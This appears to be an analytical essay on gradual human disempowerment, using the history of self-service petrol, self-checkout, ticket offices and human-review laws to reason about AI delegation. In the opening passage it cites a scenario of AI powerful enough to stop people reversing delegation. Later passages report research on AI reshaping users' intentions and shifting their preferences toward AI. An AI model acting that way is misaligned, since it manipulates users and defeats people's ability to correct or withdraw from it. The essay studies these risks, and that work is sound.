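A society might find it much harder to withdraw than one customer does. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined delegating the world's work to 100 billion AI "employees". People who then changed their minds would have nobody else to do the work, and the AI system would be powerful enough to stop them. "Eventually, you're not going to be able to roll back those changes," he said. Each person might still be free to cancel her own assistant at any time, but that wouldn't bring back the officials, accountants and teachers who once did its work.

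### When a new option harms those who refuse it

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Is more choice better than less?* (1982), challenged the usual defence of a new option, which is that anyone who dislikes it can ignore it. One of his cases is a night cashier who would rather not be able to open the safe, because being able to open it gives a robber a reason to threaten him. Once a robber is pointing a gun at him, opening the safe is the right choice, but he would have been better off without the ability to open it.

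In *Against the Right to Die* (1992), Velleman applied the same reasoning to euthanasia. He argued that offering patients a right to die could harm some of them even if they never chose wrongly. A seriously ill patient is normally alive by default, and nobody asks her why. Once she can choose to die, other people may see her survival as her decision and expect her to justify it. Refusing doesn't restore her old position, because she is now alive by choice.

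Velleman compares this to duelling in a culture obsessed with honour. Refusing a duel is humiliating only where duelling is possible, so a ban removes most people's reason to fight. He doesn't regard this as paternalism, since the aim is to protect people from the harm of being offered the choice, rather than from choosing badly. Despite his paper's title, he believes that some people are entitled to help in dying, though he opposes making it a universal right.

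Refusing to delegate to AI can carry a similar burden, though the stakes are usually much lower. An employee who takes a day to write a report needs no excuse if there is no faster way. Once AI can write one in a minute, her manager may ask why she took so long. She may understand the figures better for having worked through them, but that is hard to prove. A doctor who makes a mistake without consulting an available AI may face much more serious questions about why she didn't use it. Either of them could sensibly start using AI to avoid having to explain herself, and still be worse off than before AI was available.

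The AI may still be good on balance. It spares other employees a day of dull work, and the doctor's patients may be safer. Velleman's original paper didn't weigh his argument against opposing considerations, which could easily be stronger here.

Refusing can also become impractical. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich described a "radical monopoly", which is held by a whole type of product rather than by one company. The product displaces the other ways of meeting a need, so that people can hardly live without it. According to an essay in Ill Will, this begins when a tool starts to "paralyze autonomous action".

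*Tools for Conviviality* gives the example of transport in Mexico. In the 1930s, slow trucks ran along dirt roads between villages, and a farmer could ride to market with his pig. After 1945, the government spent its money on highways for fast cars and specialised trucks, and the old trucks disappeared from most areas. The farmer could now take a comfortable bus without his pig or sell the pig to a meat merchant's driver. His taxes helped pay for the highways, but few people like him travelled at the speeds they allowed. In two large states, fewer than 1% of the population travelled more than 15 miles in any one hour during 1970.

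Another example is housing in Massachusetts, where the share of one-family houses that owners built themselves fell from 32% in 1945 to 11% in 1970, even though building tools had improved. Illich blamed building codes, mortgage rules, unions and the market. Rising incomes may also explain part of the fall, since many people who can afford a builder would rather hire one.

In both examples, the older way of doing things disappeared partly because people stopped choosing it and partly because governments built roads that suited cars and wrote codes that suited professional builders. For AI, the equivalent would be a tax office that redesigned its forms for AI agents because most people used them. Someone who filled in her own form would then have a much harder time, even though no law required her to use an agent.

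### The case against the argument

People might understand all of this and still want to delegate. A single voter among millions has very little control over a government, and most employees have little say in how their company operates. If AI offered them better medicine, cheaper goods and more free time, they would be giving up very little influence for benefits they would enjoy every day. Kulveit and colleagues accept that living standards could rise. A critic would therefore dispute the −10 in the example, which is correct only if the losses are larger than the gains.

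Nobody has measured either side, so this objection can't be dismissed. The best reply is that influence is partly insurance. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that whoever controls the wealth from AI stops sharing it. The chance that people still receive it after 50 years is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If the sharing stopped, citizens could resist only if they still had real influence. The 2% is invented, and the reply is much weaker if the true figure is close to zero.

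Krook thinks the loss would be serious even if AI always acted in people's best interests. He compares it to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for an adult who can't make them safely. But a court can impose a conservatorship on someone against her will. A person who can dismiss her AI whenever she likes is more like the client of a good lawyer, so the seriousness of the loss again depends largely on whether she can withdraw.

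A second objection is that people can see a problem coming and change the rules. In the 21-actor example, even when ten actors have delegated and are each 1 ahead, the other eleven, each 10 behind, could outvote them and ban delegation. New Jersey drivers still have gas station attendants because the law requires them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a broader version of this criticism. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that speeds the process up but leave out the feedback that would slow it down. They describe a society moving toward catastrophe without serious opposition, though new technologies have often provoked conflict. People's beliefs about AI also affect what they do about it. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of losing control could similarly lead to protests, new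 laws or boycotts long before anyone lost it.

Jedlička gives good reason to doubt that the process would run smoothly to the end, though he doesn't predict a safe outcome, because the conflict itself could be very disruptive. Opposition may also come too late. It works while governments still need workers, taxpayers and voters, and by Kulveit and colleagues' account that need weakens as delegation spreads. Competition between countries is another obstacle. A parliament can bind every firm in its own country but not rival countries, so a country that limits delegation may fall behind them in growth or military strength.

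*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests how voting could continue but matter less. Institutions that rely on AI for quick answers stop employing people who could challenge those answers. Citizens keep the vote, but nobody in government has the expertise to carry out a different policy. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with measures such as a public right to contest decisions. The simulation assumes these feedback loops exist, so it illustrates the argument but can't test it.

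Some evidence for the objection comes from groups whose work nobody needs. Retired people contribute little labour, but governments in rich democracies pay them large pensions, partly because they vote. A defender of the argument could answer that these governments still depend on workers, who have parents and expect to retire. Pensions might be less secure if hardly anyone worked, though no country has tried this.

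A third objection is that good AI could give people more control. A voter who would never read a 900-page bill could ask an AI how the bill would affect her rent. A tenant could get advice as good as the advice her landlord gets. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests.

This could be right, and it would turn the costs in the 21-actor example into benefits. But it requires the AI not to change people's goals, which is difficult if they talk to it every day. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that an AI built to satisfy people's intentions can take a shortcut by changing those intentions into ones that are easier to satisfy. In the paper's simulations, truthful and non-coercive AI drastically changed simulated people's values even when its influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than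 other influences. Real people are much more complicated, so the result shows only that weak influence can add up.

The gain in control might also be uneven. If the tenant and the landlord both get better advice, the tenant may be no stronger in a dispute than before, and if the landlord can afford a better AI, the tenant may be weaker.

The last objection is that nothing in the history of self-service suggests that people who stop using a service lose control over their government. A shopper whose favourite staffed checkout closes still has her job, her savings and her vote. Self-service spread for a century without obviously making citizens less powerful, and employment at American petrol retailers rose while attendants were disappearing.

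Kulveit and colleagues could accept all of this, because their argument depends more on the cashier's role as a worker than on the service she provides. Earlier machines left the economy and the state dependent on human labour in general, even when they removed particular jobs, so the record of self-service can't show what would happen if that dependence ended. Its evidence is about a much smaller loss, in which individually reasonable choices remove an option that some people still need.

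### What experts expect

Saeri and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025, asking them to estimate the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030. Over three rounds, the experts gave their reasons, saw other experts' reasons and could revise their answers.

On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from AI concentrating power and wealth at 18% if governments and companies carried on as usual, and at 11% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. Even with precautions, the estimates for all 24 risks stayed above 5%. Those risks come from a standard classification that includes the loss of human agency and autonomy, so the estimate for that risk was presumably above 5% too.

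Those numbers are less alarming than they look because the survey defined catastrophe broadly. The definition included more than a million deaths, but also global damage to democratic norms and more than $100 billion in financial losses, which a single bad hurricane can cause. The 18% also refers to power concentrating in particular groups, such as the owners of AI companies. This might be a step toward gradual disempowerment, but some people would still be in charge.

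Overreliance on AI, which is closer to everyday delegation, ranked 8th when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, and 20th when experts rated the severity of risks only in areas they knew well. Perhaps they expect overreliance to be common but rarely catastrophic, but the two rankings also came from partly different groups of people. And those who predict a gradual loss of control expect it to take time, so five years is a short period in which to look for its results.

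## Rules and decisions that keep a person available

The staffed option sometimes survives long after most people could do without it. In some places the law requires firms to keep it. Elsewhere, customers have stopped a closure, or a firm has decided that it replaced too many of its staff. Keeping people available costs money, and customers who would rather use the machine pay part of that cost.

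### Petrol attendants by law

In 1968, 23 American states banned self-service petrol, according to Johnson and Romeo (2000). By 1992 only New Jersey and Oregon still did, along with a few towns in Massachusetts and New York. Lawmakers usually said the bans would protect public safety and jobs.

The bans kept attendants at the pumps. Basker and colleagues found that between 1977 and 1992, fewer than 5% of pumps were self-service in places with a ban, compared with 70% elsewhere. Even those few may be reporting errors or pumps at exempt stations, such as those serving private fleets.

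Another stated aim of the bans was to protect small stations. Johnson and Romeo found that the bans gave these stations little protection, though they did slow the spread of stations with convenience stores. The two bans also raised retail margins by about 3 to 5 cents a gallon.

The best recent estimate of the cost comes from Oregon, which began letting drivers in counties with fewer than 40,000 people fill their own tanks in January 2018. *Self-service bans and gasoline prices* (Melo, 2024) compared price changes in those counties with changes in larger ones that kept the ban, and estimated that self-service lowered prices by 4.4 cents a gallon. A driver who buys the national average of 656 gallons a year would save about $29, or 46 cents on the 10.5-gallon fill used earlier.

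A complete ban probably costs more than that. Oregon's small counties could already allow self-service between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. under a 2015 law, according to an analysis by the Oregon Legislature, so the 2018 change mainly affected the daytime. Wages are also lower in rural Oregon than in the state's cities or in New Jersey. In a research summary for the Cato Institute, Melo therefore expects a larger effect in Oregon's cities and New Jersey. A former head of New Jersey's station owners' association predicted a saving of 15 cents or more.

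But East Oregonian's *AAA* (2023) quotes Dodds, of the motoring organisation AAA, as saying that the ban was not a significant factor in Oregon's prices and that the whole region has always been expensive. Both views could be right, because a few cents would hardly change Oregon's rank among states.

Whether an attendant is worth 46 cents depends on the driver. Someone who would pay $1 to stay in the car on a wet night gains 54 cents from the ban, while someone who would rather pump her own petrol pays 46 cents for a service she doesn't want.

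New Jersey is now the last state to require full service at all gas stations, and most of its voters seem happy with that. In FDU Poll's *NJ Voters Still Prefer Full Service at the Pumps* (2026), 64% supported the rule and 24% opposed it, almost the same as in 2012. Support wasn't confined to older voters; it was 68% among those aged 30 and under and 61% among those over 64. But the question didn't mention price, and many young New Jersey drivers may never have tried self-service.

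Oregon adopted a compromise in 2023. In 16 counties, stations can make up to half their pumps self-service but must keep attendants at the rest and charge the same price at both, according to the State of Oregon's *Self-Serve Fueling*. The other 20 counties are rural and have no such requirement, but any station with an employee on duty must help disabled drivers refuel.

The equal price spreads the attendants' wages over all drivers, which prevents the rising charge behind the tipping point described earlier. It also removes any discount for self-service, so the choice of pump is unusually close to voluntary adoption. A count of which pumps Oregon drivers use would therefore be better evidence of what they want than most of the other evidence from petrol stations.

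Fortune (2023) reported that opponents still worried full service would disappear and leave older and disabled drivers without help. An equal price can't prevent lawmakers from repealing the rule requiring attendants. If nearly everyone comes to use the self-service pumps, few voters will notice a later bill that removes the attendants.

### Staffing rules for self-checkout

Rhode Island has passed the first statewide limit on self-checkout, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026) requires grocery stores to open at least one staffed lane for every three self-checkout machines in operation. An employee can't have other duties while monitoring the machines. The ratio doesn't apply before 8 a.m., after 8 p.m. or during severe weather and emergencies.

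A first violation brings only a written warning. After that, a store is fined four times its highest hourly wage for clerks for each day it breaks the rule, up to $500. If that wage is $20, the fine is $80 a day, while staffing one more lane from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. costs $240, so a store could save $160 a day by paying the fine. The state's law on deceptive trade practices is a stronger threat, because a store also breaks that law if it still hasn't complied 30 days after receiving notice.

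The bill became milder over the years. According to Legal Newsline, the 2023 version required one staffed lane per machine and allowed at most eight machines, and the 2025 version required one staffed lane for every two machines and allowed at most six. The final law has no maximum number of machines.

The law's supporters wanted to protect jobs as well as customers. Megan Cotter, who sponsored the bill in the House, complained that self-checkout pushes cashiers from full-time into part-time work. The governor described the law as "preserving choice" and thanked the grocery workers' union, according to News Radio 920's *Governor Signs Restrictions On Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026).

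Grocers argued that the law would make service worse. Tracy Anthony of Clements Marketplace, a small local grocer, said the company hadn't cut its checkout staff after installing machines, but often couldn't find cover when employees called in sick. The law would then require it to turn machines off. A store with two cashiers and six machines could run only three machines if one cashier were ill, so everyone would wait longer.

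Anthony's objection points to a gap in the law, which sets a ratio of staffed lanes to machines but no maximum wait. A store with three machines and one staffed lane could comply even if the queue for that lane took 15 minutes. The law also doesn't limit how many machines one employee can watch, so a store with four staffed lanes open could have a single attendant for twelve machines.

Long Beach, California, addressed that second problem in 2025 with an ordinance that requires one employee for every three self-checkout machines. According to LAist's *Long Beach is first city in the nation to impose new check-out*, stores must also open a staffed lane before opening any machine, limit self-checkout to 15 items and exclude locked-up goods from self-checkout. The city's main aim was to reduce theft.

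Of 13 affected stores, ten responded by closing their self-checkout lanes completely, and the other three restricted them. Donegan (2026), in *Monday Morning Coffee*, takes these figures from an August 2026 city memo based on interviews with managers and company representatives. Some chains said the rules made them more cautious about opening new stores in the city.

The closures are puzzling if the staffing ratio was the only problem. In the earlier example, a machine and a cashier each served 30 customers an hour. At $20 an hour, a cashier costs 67 cents per customer, while an attendant costs 8 cents when watching eight machines and 22 cents when watching three, so a store should hire the extra attendants and keep its machines. But if each machine serves only 10 customers an hour, an attendant watching three also costs 67 cents per customer, and the machines save nothing.

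Other parts of the ordinance probably contributed. Managers said the complicated rules were their biggest problem. For example, a bag of fruit can take a shopper past 15 items because each piece counts separately. The ordinance also lets people sue over alleged violations.

Retailers say that customers now have fewer lanes and longer queues, while union representatives say that the law has lightened their members' work, improved service and made stores safer. Both have an interest in the answer, and the memo summarises their opinions without measuring theft or waiting times. But shoppers who preferred the machine now have to use a cashier at most of these stores, so they have no choice, like customers elsewhere who have to use a machine.

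Neighbouring Costa Mesa introduced a similar rule in April 2026, and its council will review the effects in 2027, according to the city's *Self-Checkout Ordinance*. If the review measures queues, theft and staff hours, other cities will have data to rely on rather than the two sides' opinions.

### The ticket offices that stayed open

In July 2023, 13 train companies announced plans that would have closed most of England's railway ticket offices. The offices' share of ticket sales had fallen from about 82% in the mid-1990s to 12%, according to the industry's Rail Delivery Group. In the earlier invented example, a staffed option with 12% of customers was below the tipping point.

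The offices survived because the companies couldn't close them on their own. A train company that wants to make a major change to opening hours must post the proposal at the station and invite comments. An independent passenger watchdog then judges whether the change would improve service or cost-effectiveness, and whether people could still buy tickets easily. If the watchdog objects, the company must withdraw the plan or ask the government to decide. This procedure still applied in March 2026, according to Transport Focus (2026), the watchdog for most of the country.

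Transport Focus's *Ticket office consultation* (2023) reports that the watchdog received 585,178 responses, of which 583,166 objected to the plans and 721 supported them. Responses to its London counterpart brought the total to about 750,000. These figures partly reflect good organisation, as the RMT rail union and a workers' campaign group supplied ready-made messages, and one person could object to every company's plan separately. A follow-up survey of 4,156 respondents found that almost half were over 65 and a fifth had a long-term condition that limited their daily activities, so they included many of the people most likely to need a member of staff.

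During the consultation, most companies agreed to keep the staffing hours they had intended to cut, and some promised better facilities for people who pay in cash. Transport Focus still objected in October 2023 because it was concerned about queues at ticket machines and about new, untested "Welcome Points" for passengers needing help. The government then said the plans did not meet its "high thresholds" and asked the companies to withdraw them, according to The Independent's *Government U-turns on rail ticket office closure plans*.

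Many passengers also feared that the closures would remove their protection against later staff cuts. The duty to consult applied to ticket offices, so a company that had closed one might no longer have to consult anyone before reducing the station's staff. Transport Focus wanted a replacement procedure in place before the closures.

Consultation doesn't always work this well. *Saving ScotRail* (Eslamdoust, 2025) describes a Scottish plan to cut opening hours at 101 stations. The government justified the plan with a consultation held two years earlier, in which most respondents had opposed the cuts. Eslamdoust leads a union that campaigned against the plan, so this is one side's account, but it shows that a duty to consult is much weaker if nobody has to act on the answers.

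The English result may also have kept some staff in the wrong place. Transport Focus supported moving staff out from behind the ticket window at some stations so they could help people with machines, platforms and luggage. A passenger in a wheelchair may get more help from an employee on the platform than from one behind glass. But if the company later cuts that employee's hours, the passenger loses the help on the platform as well as the ticket window.

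### Retailers that changed their minds

Booths, a supermarket chain in northern England, decided in 2023 to remove self-checkouts from all but two of its 28 stores. Its managing director said customers found the machines slow, unreliable and impersonal, according to *A grocery chain is removing self-checkout after realizing executives hate it* (Mollman, 2023). Booths sells a lot of loose fruit and baked goods, which shoppers have to identify on a screen, and an employee has to check the age of anyone buying alcohol.

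These problems make a machine more trouble to use on every visit, so its advantage may have been small from the start. Booths also sells itself on personal service. A discount supermarket with packaged goods would have less reason to remove its machines, and the experts quoted in Which?'s *Unexpected item in bagging area* doubted that the large chains would follow Booths. Booths kept the machines in its two busiest stores, where queues would be the biggest problem.

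Tesco made a smaller retreat when it added staffed tills to a shop it had opened without checkouts in 2021. A customer's petition asking the chain to stop replacing staff with machines collected more than 243,000 signatures, according to Mollman. Unlike the train companies, Tesco didn't need anyone's permission, and it continued to test new kinds of self-checkout despite the petition.

The Dutch supermarket chain Jumbo went further and added a slower staffed checkout for customers who want a conversation. It opened the first *kletskassa*, or chat checkout, in the summer of 2019. In 2021 it announced plans for about 200, mainly where loneliness was a significant problem, according to Retail Insight Network's *How a Dutch supermarket turned checkout lanes into social spaces*. The lanes are part of a health ministry programme against loneliness. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that more than half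 of the 1.3 million people over 75 in the Netherlands say they regularly feel lonely.

Supermarkets usually judge a till by how fast it moves, and chatty customers slow it down. A separate lane lets Jumbo keep these customers without delaying people in a hurry. The arrangement works as long as Jumbo thinks the goodwill and publicity are worth a cashier's wages. Customers have no right to the lanes, so Jumbo could close them at any time.

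### Access to cash

Some governments protect access to cash but not the bank branches that provide it. In Britain, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave the financial regulator power over access to cash, and the regulator's rules took effect in September 2024. Before a large bank closes a branch or cash machine, it must assess whether local people and businesses would still have reasonable access. If the closure would leave a significant gap, the bank must fill it first.

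The replacement might be a cash machine, a deposit service or a banking hub, which is a counter that several banks share. Only some of these involve an employee, so an older customer who can still get cash may no longer have a teller to explain a strange letter from the bank. The rules also don't require shops to accept cash.

Since October 2024, consumers in Norway have had a clearer right to pay in cash at ordinary shops. The right doesn't cover vending machines or unstaffed premises, so a shop could avoid the duty to accept cash by removing its staff. This exemption could slightly increase the incentive to remove cashiers, even though the rule is meant to protect people who avoid digital payment.

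### Reaching a person and changing the outcome

When AI makes a decision or answers a complaint, the law can guarantee access to a person, or access to a person who can correct mistakes. Suppose a bank's AI closes a customer's account by mistake. A right to reach a person gets her an employee on the telephone, but this doesn't help her if the employee can only read out the AI's decision. To correct the mistake, the employee needs enough time to look at the case, the skill to recognise the error and the authority to reopen the account.

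Spain's customer service law, passed in December 2025, mainly guarantees that customers can reach a person. Large companies, and providers of basic services such as energy and telecommunications, must let callers speak to a person instead of offering only an automated system, and must normally answer within three minutes. Companies had a year to adapt, so the main duties begin at the end of December 2026. The law addresses the most common worry in the Gartner survey, that AI would make it harder to reach a person, but the person who answers may still have no power over the decision.

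Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has restricted fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. A firm can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, the law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

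The word "alone" could have let firms avoid the article by paying somebody to approve whatever the machine decided. European regulators have said that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, when it found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic role in some decisions to remove drivers from the app.

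Lawmakers can also narrow these rights. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets firms automate more decisions, as long as people can ask for human intervention afterwards. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed clarifying that a firm can automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in hiring and credit scoring, whether or not anyone complains. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, and organisations using them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in late 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them for uses such as hiring until as late as December 2027.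 Rejected applicants can ask for an explanation in some cases, but the Act gives them no right to speak to the person overseeing the system.

California's privacy regulator has defined precisely what makes a person a real decision-maker. Its rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such systems have until January 2027 to comply. The rules cover important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans and healthcare, when a machine replaces human judgement. A business avoids them only if a person knows how to interpret the machine's output, examines it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. People can generally opt out of automated decisions covered by the rules, unless the business lets them appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the result or another exception applies.

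| Law | Can the person affected reach someone? | What must that person have? |
|---|---|---|
| Spain's customer service law | Yes, usually within three minutes | Training, but not power over the decision |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, for some fully automated decisions | Competence and authority, according to regulators |
| EU AI Act | Not necessarily | Competence, training and authority |
| California's rules | Often, through an appeal | Knowledge of the system and authority |

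Time is the hardest of the three to secure. Suppose a company receives 200 appeals a day and a proper review takes 20 minutes. One reviewer can handle 24 appeals in an eight-hour day, so the company needs nine reviewers. If it employs only one, each appeal gets 2.4 minutes. That reviewer may be well trained and free to overturn any decision, but will probably uphold nearly all of them.

A regulator could test for this by slipping cases with known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. The share of decisions the reviewer overturns is less useful on its own, because a low share could mean either that the AI is accurate or that nobody is really checking it.

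### When the staffed option survives

Where people kept a staffed option, somebody had usually organised the users, often a union whose members' jobs were also at risk. Unions supported the laws in Rhode Island and Long Beach and mobilised passengers against the ticket office closures. Union support helps people who need staff, but the interests of workers and customers can differ. A union has a reason to defend a ticket window even where passengers would benefit more from someone on the platform.

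It also helps if people can picture the harm. A passenger can easily imagine arriving at a station with no staff. The harm from a rushed review of a loan application is much harder to picture, because the applicant may never learn that the decision was wrong or that the reviewer spent only two minutes on it.

Public anger has more effect when ignoring it hurts the provider. First Chicago was losing customers to banks with free tellers, and the train companies needed approval. Tesco faced a large petition but little other pressure. Booths needed no campaign because it had decided its machines were bad for a business built on service.

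Timing probably matters as much as any of these. When people in England objected to ticket office closures, the staff, windows and routines were still in place, so the companies only had to keep them. Reopening a closed office would have meant hiring and training people for customers who had already found another way to buy tickets. A company that uses AI to replace telephone staff as they leave may never announce a closure, which gives customers no obvious moment to object.

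These patterns come from a handful of cases, most of them well known because the staffed option survived. Failed campaigns are easier to miss, so the conditions may be less reliable than they look. Some passengers also needed staff at the smaller Dutch railway stations that switched to machines.

### The case against mandates

Some of the objections to these laws are sound. A mandate makes people pay for a service they may not want, as Oregon's price data show. It can also take away an option that customers like, as in Long Beach. Rhode Island's grocers fairly complain that pharmacies and hardware stores can use the same machines without following the same rules. A city's mandate may also send new stores across its border, though that is less of a problem for a state.

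The claim that customers prefer machines is weaker. The Rhode Island Food Dealers Association cited a study in which 44% of American grocery shoppers preferred self-checkout, so a majority didn't express that preference. The association's director also said that traditional lanes are always available. That may be true in Rhode Island today, but the economics of staffing don't guarantee it, and a store can understaff its lanes until they are unusable long before it closes them.

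A mandate also tends to protect a particular job or piece of equipment, such as a petrol attendant or a ticket window, rather than the help people need. Rules about the result can be more flexible. For example, a law could set a maximum wait for help and let the firm decide whether a cashier, a roaming employee or a shared counter provides it. But inspectors can count open lanes in a minute, whereas to check waiting times they need records that the firm itself usually keeps.

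## How well self-service predicts what will happen with AI

Petrol pumps and self-checkouts can help predict what happens with AI only if the cases are similar enough. Reference-class forecasting is a method for this kind of inference. Forecasters collect similar past cases and use their outcomes as a starting point for predicting the new one. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) traces it to 1979 work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and says the method corrects the optimism of people who plan a project by thinking only about its own details.

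According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), forecasting a project's cost by comparing it with other projects was first put to practical use in 2004, for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated a cost of £255 million and added 25% for surprises and optimism, for a total of about £319 million. Forecasters compared the line with 46 other rail projects and put the likely cost at £357 million, with an even chance of going over. Cutting that chance to 20% would have required a budget of £400 million.

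The forecast depends heavily on the choice of cases. The £357 million comes from adding the British government's usual correction for rail, 40%, to the £255 million estimate. The correction for roads was only 15%. Forecasters who classed the tram with roads would have predicted £293 million, and the promoters' £319 million would have looked cautious.

Forecasters can also use their own judgement of the new case, but only to the extent that such judgements have proved reliable:

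forecast = class average + *r* × (own estimate − class average)

Here *r* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely past predictions matched the results. If similar projects cost $7 billion on average, the forecaster's own estimate is $4 billion and *r* is 0.6, the forecast is $5.2 billion. If *r* is 0.1, it is $6.7 billion. Nobody has a record of predicting what happens when a society delegates its judgement to machines, so *r* for AI must be low. The forecast therefore stays close to the average of the reference class, and depends mostly on which class the forecaster chooses.

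| Past case | What happened | What it would predict for AI |
|---|---|---|
| American petrol stations | Attendants nearly disappeared in about 25 years | Human service becomes rare |
| American bank branches, 1988–2004 | Cash machines spread, but the number of tellers barely fell | People stay and do different work |
| Supermarkets | Cashiers and self-checkouts work side by side | Both survive |
| The Keedoozle automated grocery | The machine disappeared | AI retreats |

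One useful test of a reference class is whether the new case is about as similar to the past cases as they are to one another. The Edinburgh tram probably passes this test. AI doesn't, because a cash machine and a self-checkout have far more in common with each other than either has with a program that plans holidays and advises people on their marriages. Self-service is therefore more an analogy than a true reference class, so it can suggest what to look for but not how likely it is.

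Self-service is especially weak evidence about outcomes that have never happened. Suppose ten services have moved to machines and none of the changes made people lose control over their society. If each change had carried a 26% risk, the chance of seeing no such loss in ten would be 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. So even if AI belongs in the same class, ten cases without such a loss rule out a very high risk but not a lower one that would still be worrying.

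### The machines that failed

The best-known self-service machines are the ones that lasted, so they make success look more common than it was. Clarence Saunders, who had succeeded with Piggly Wiggly, later opened an automated grocery in Memphis called the Keedoozle. Customers looked at samples, used a key to record what they wanted, and took the record to a cashier, who started machinery that sent the goods down a conveyor belt. "It can't miss," Saunders said, according to Cosgrove, but all three of his attempts failed.

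The most sophisticated version of the Keedoozle opened in 1948 and closed in 1949. LIFE's *What the Future of Shopping Looked Like in 1949* explains that it worked well with one or two shoppers but mixed up orders or stopped completely at busy times. Crowding had pushed airline passengers toward the kiosk, but it made the Keedoozle fail.

Amazon's checkout-free shops are a more complicated case. Its Just Walk Out system uses cameras and weight sensors to track what customers take from the shelves, so they can leave without stopping to pay. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* reports that Amazon installed the system in 47 Fresh supermarkets, then decided to replace it in most of them with trolleys on which customers scan their own goods. In January 2026 Amazon announced it would close all 57 remaining Fresh shops and its 14 Go convenience stores.

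An analyst quoted in *Amazon Fresh grocery stores closing, including 2 on LI* (Parrish, 2026) thought the stores might have been doing reasonably well, but not well enough to justify the cost of the technology. He also doubted that anyone chooses where to buy bananas and milk because of it. Amazon had already planned to remove the technology from most of the supermarkets that had it, so their closure is weak evidence of whether shoppers liked it.

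Amazon says Just Walk Out still runs in more than 360 locations owned by other companies, and cut the wait at one hospital cafeteria from 25 minutes to 3. Amazon sells the system and presumably chose a flattering example. Still, saving 22 minutes is worth $6.60 at the rate used earlier, far more than most supermarket shoppers could save. Counting Just Walk Out as a single failure or success would be misleading, because the same system can fail in one place and succeed in another.

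Survivorship bias matters more when predicting what will happen to a new product than to one that has already survived. Suppose shops try 20 kinds of machine, 12 fail, and 4 of the 8 survivors eventually replace the staff. Then 50% of the survivors replace staff, but only 20% of all the machines tried do. The better starting estimate is 20% for a new product, such as an AI waiter, and closer to 50% for chatbots, which have clearly survived.

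The Keedoozle and Just Walk Out were both meant to take work away from the customer, and in both cases a format that gave the work back did better, at least for a while. Basker and colleagues describe self-service as a way around tasks that are hard to automate, such as handling awkward objects and knowing what the customer wants. The customer is already there and can do both. If they are right, stores adopted self-service partly because machines couldn't do these tasks. AI that can do them would reduce the need for the customer's labour, so the Keedoozle's jammed conveyor belts are weak evidence against such AI. Amazon's difficulty in making Just Walk Out profitable is better evidence, because an AI product can work perfectly and still cost too much.

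Self-service technology that lasts can still look like a failure for years. The Economist ran a column in January 2026 on self-checkout as a parable of technology adoption, but the lesson depends on when adoption is judged. Big Y and other American chains replaced their machines with cashiers long before Booths did, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Supermarket Self-Checkouts Being Replaced With People*. Someone writing then could have concluded that customers had rejected the idea.

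Self-checkout handled 55% of grocery transactions in 2022, according to a study cited in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Self-checkout a Failed Experiment?*, although the article says some people call it a failure because of theft and other losses. The trade association FMI's figure for 2020 was only 29%, so the two probably cover different shops. Klarna's return to human agents could similarly be only a pause in its use of AI.

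### How AI differs from self-service

Self-checkout adds to the customer's work, but an AI assistant reduces it. Effort was one of the main complaints about self-checkout, and *The cost of convenience* (Ulrich, 2026) describes research by business professor Mathieu Lajante into the technology's hidden drawbacks. In the earlier example, extra work that felt like losing 70 cents was enough to put a shopper off. An assistant that saves her an hour on a letter to her landlord is worth $18 to her. This difference suggests that AI will be adopted more widely than self-service would predict, and that people will lose more skill. Drivers who serve themselves learn to fill a tank, but people who stop writing letters get out of practice.

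A petrol pump also makes no decisions for the driver, though it can break or measure wrongly. People have been reluctant to give up their own decisions, so they could be slower to delegate them to AI than they were to adopt self-service petrol. But once they do delegate, mistakes are harder to notice. A driver can see that the tank is full, but a tenant may never learn that a letter AI wrote for her conceded a point she could have won. The self-service record therefore probably overstates both how willing people are to delegate decisions and how well they can supervise the results.

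AI is also general, so it could shrink many staffed options at once. Suppose ten services each have a 30% chance of losing their human staff within a decade. On average three will lose them, whether the risks are independent or shared. But the chance that all ten lose their staff is about 6 in a million (0.3¹⁰) if the risks are independent, and 30% if a single cause determines all ten outcomes. Petrol stations and banks changed at different times and for largely separate reasons, so averages from their history could be about right and still be almost useless for estimating the worst case. But a shared cause is easier for lawmakers to see. Spain's customer service law covers many industries at once, which nobody attempted for petrol attendants and bank tellers.

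Another difference is that AI can persuade the people who use it. A fuel pump can't make drivers prefer it by sympathising with them or criticising the attendant. In the 28-day study conducted with OpenAI, personal conversations with an AI shifted people's preferences toward AI. This makes a return to human service less likely than the history of self-service suggests, though we can only guess by how much. But shops also persuade customers, by having employees steer them toward the machines, and a company could train its AI to suggest a person when one would be better.

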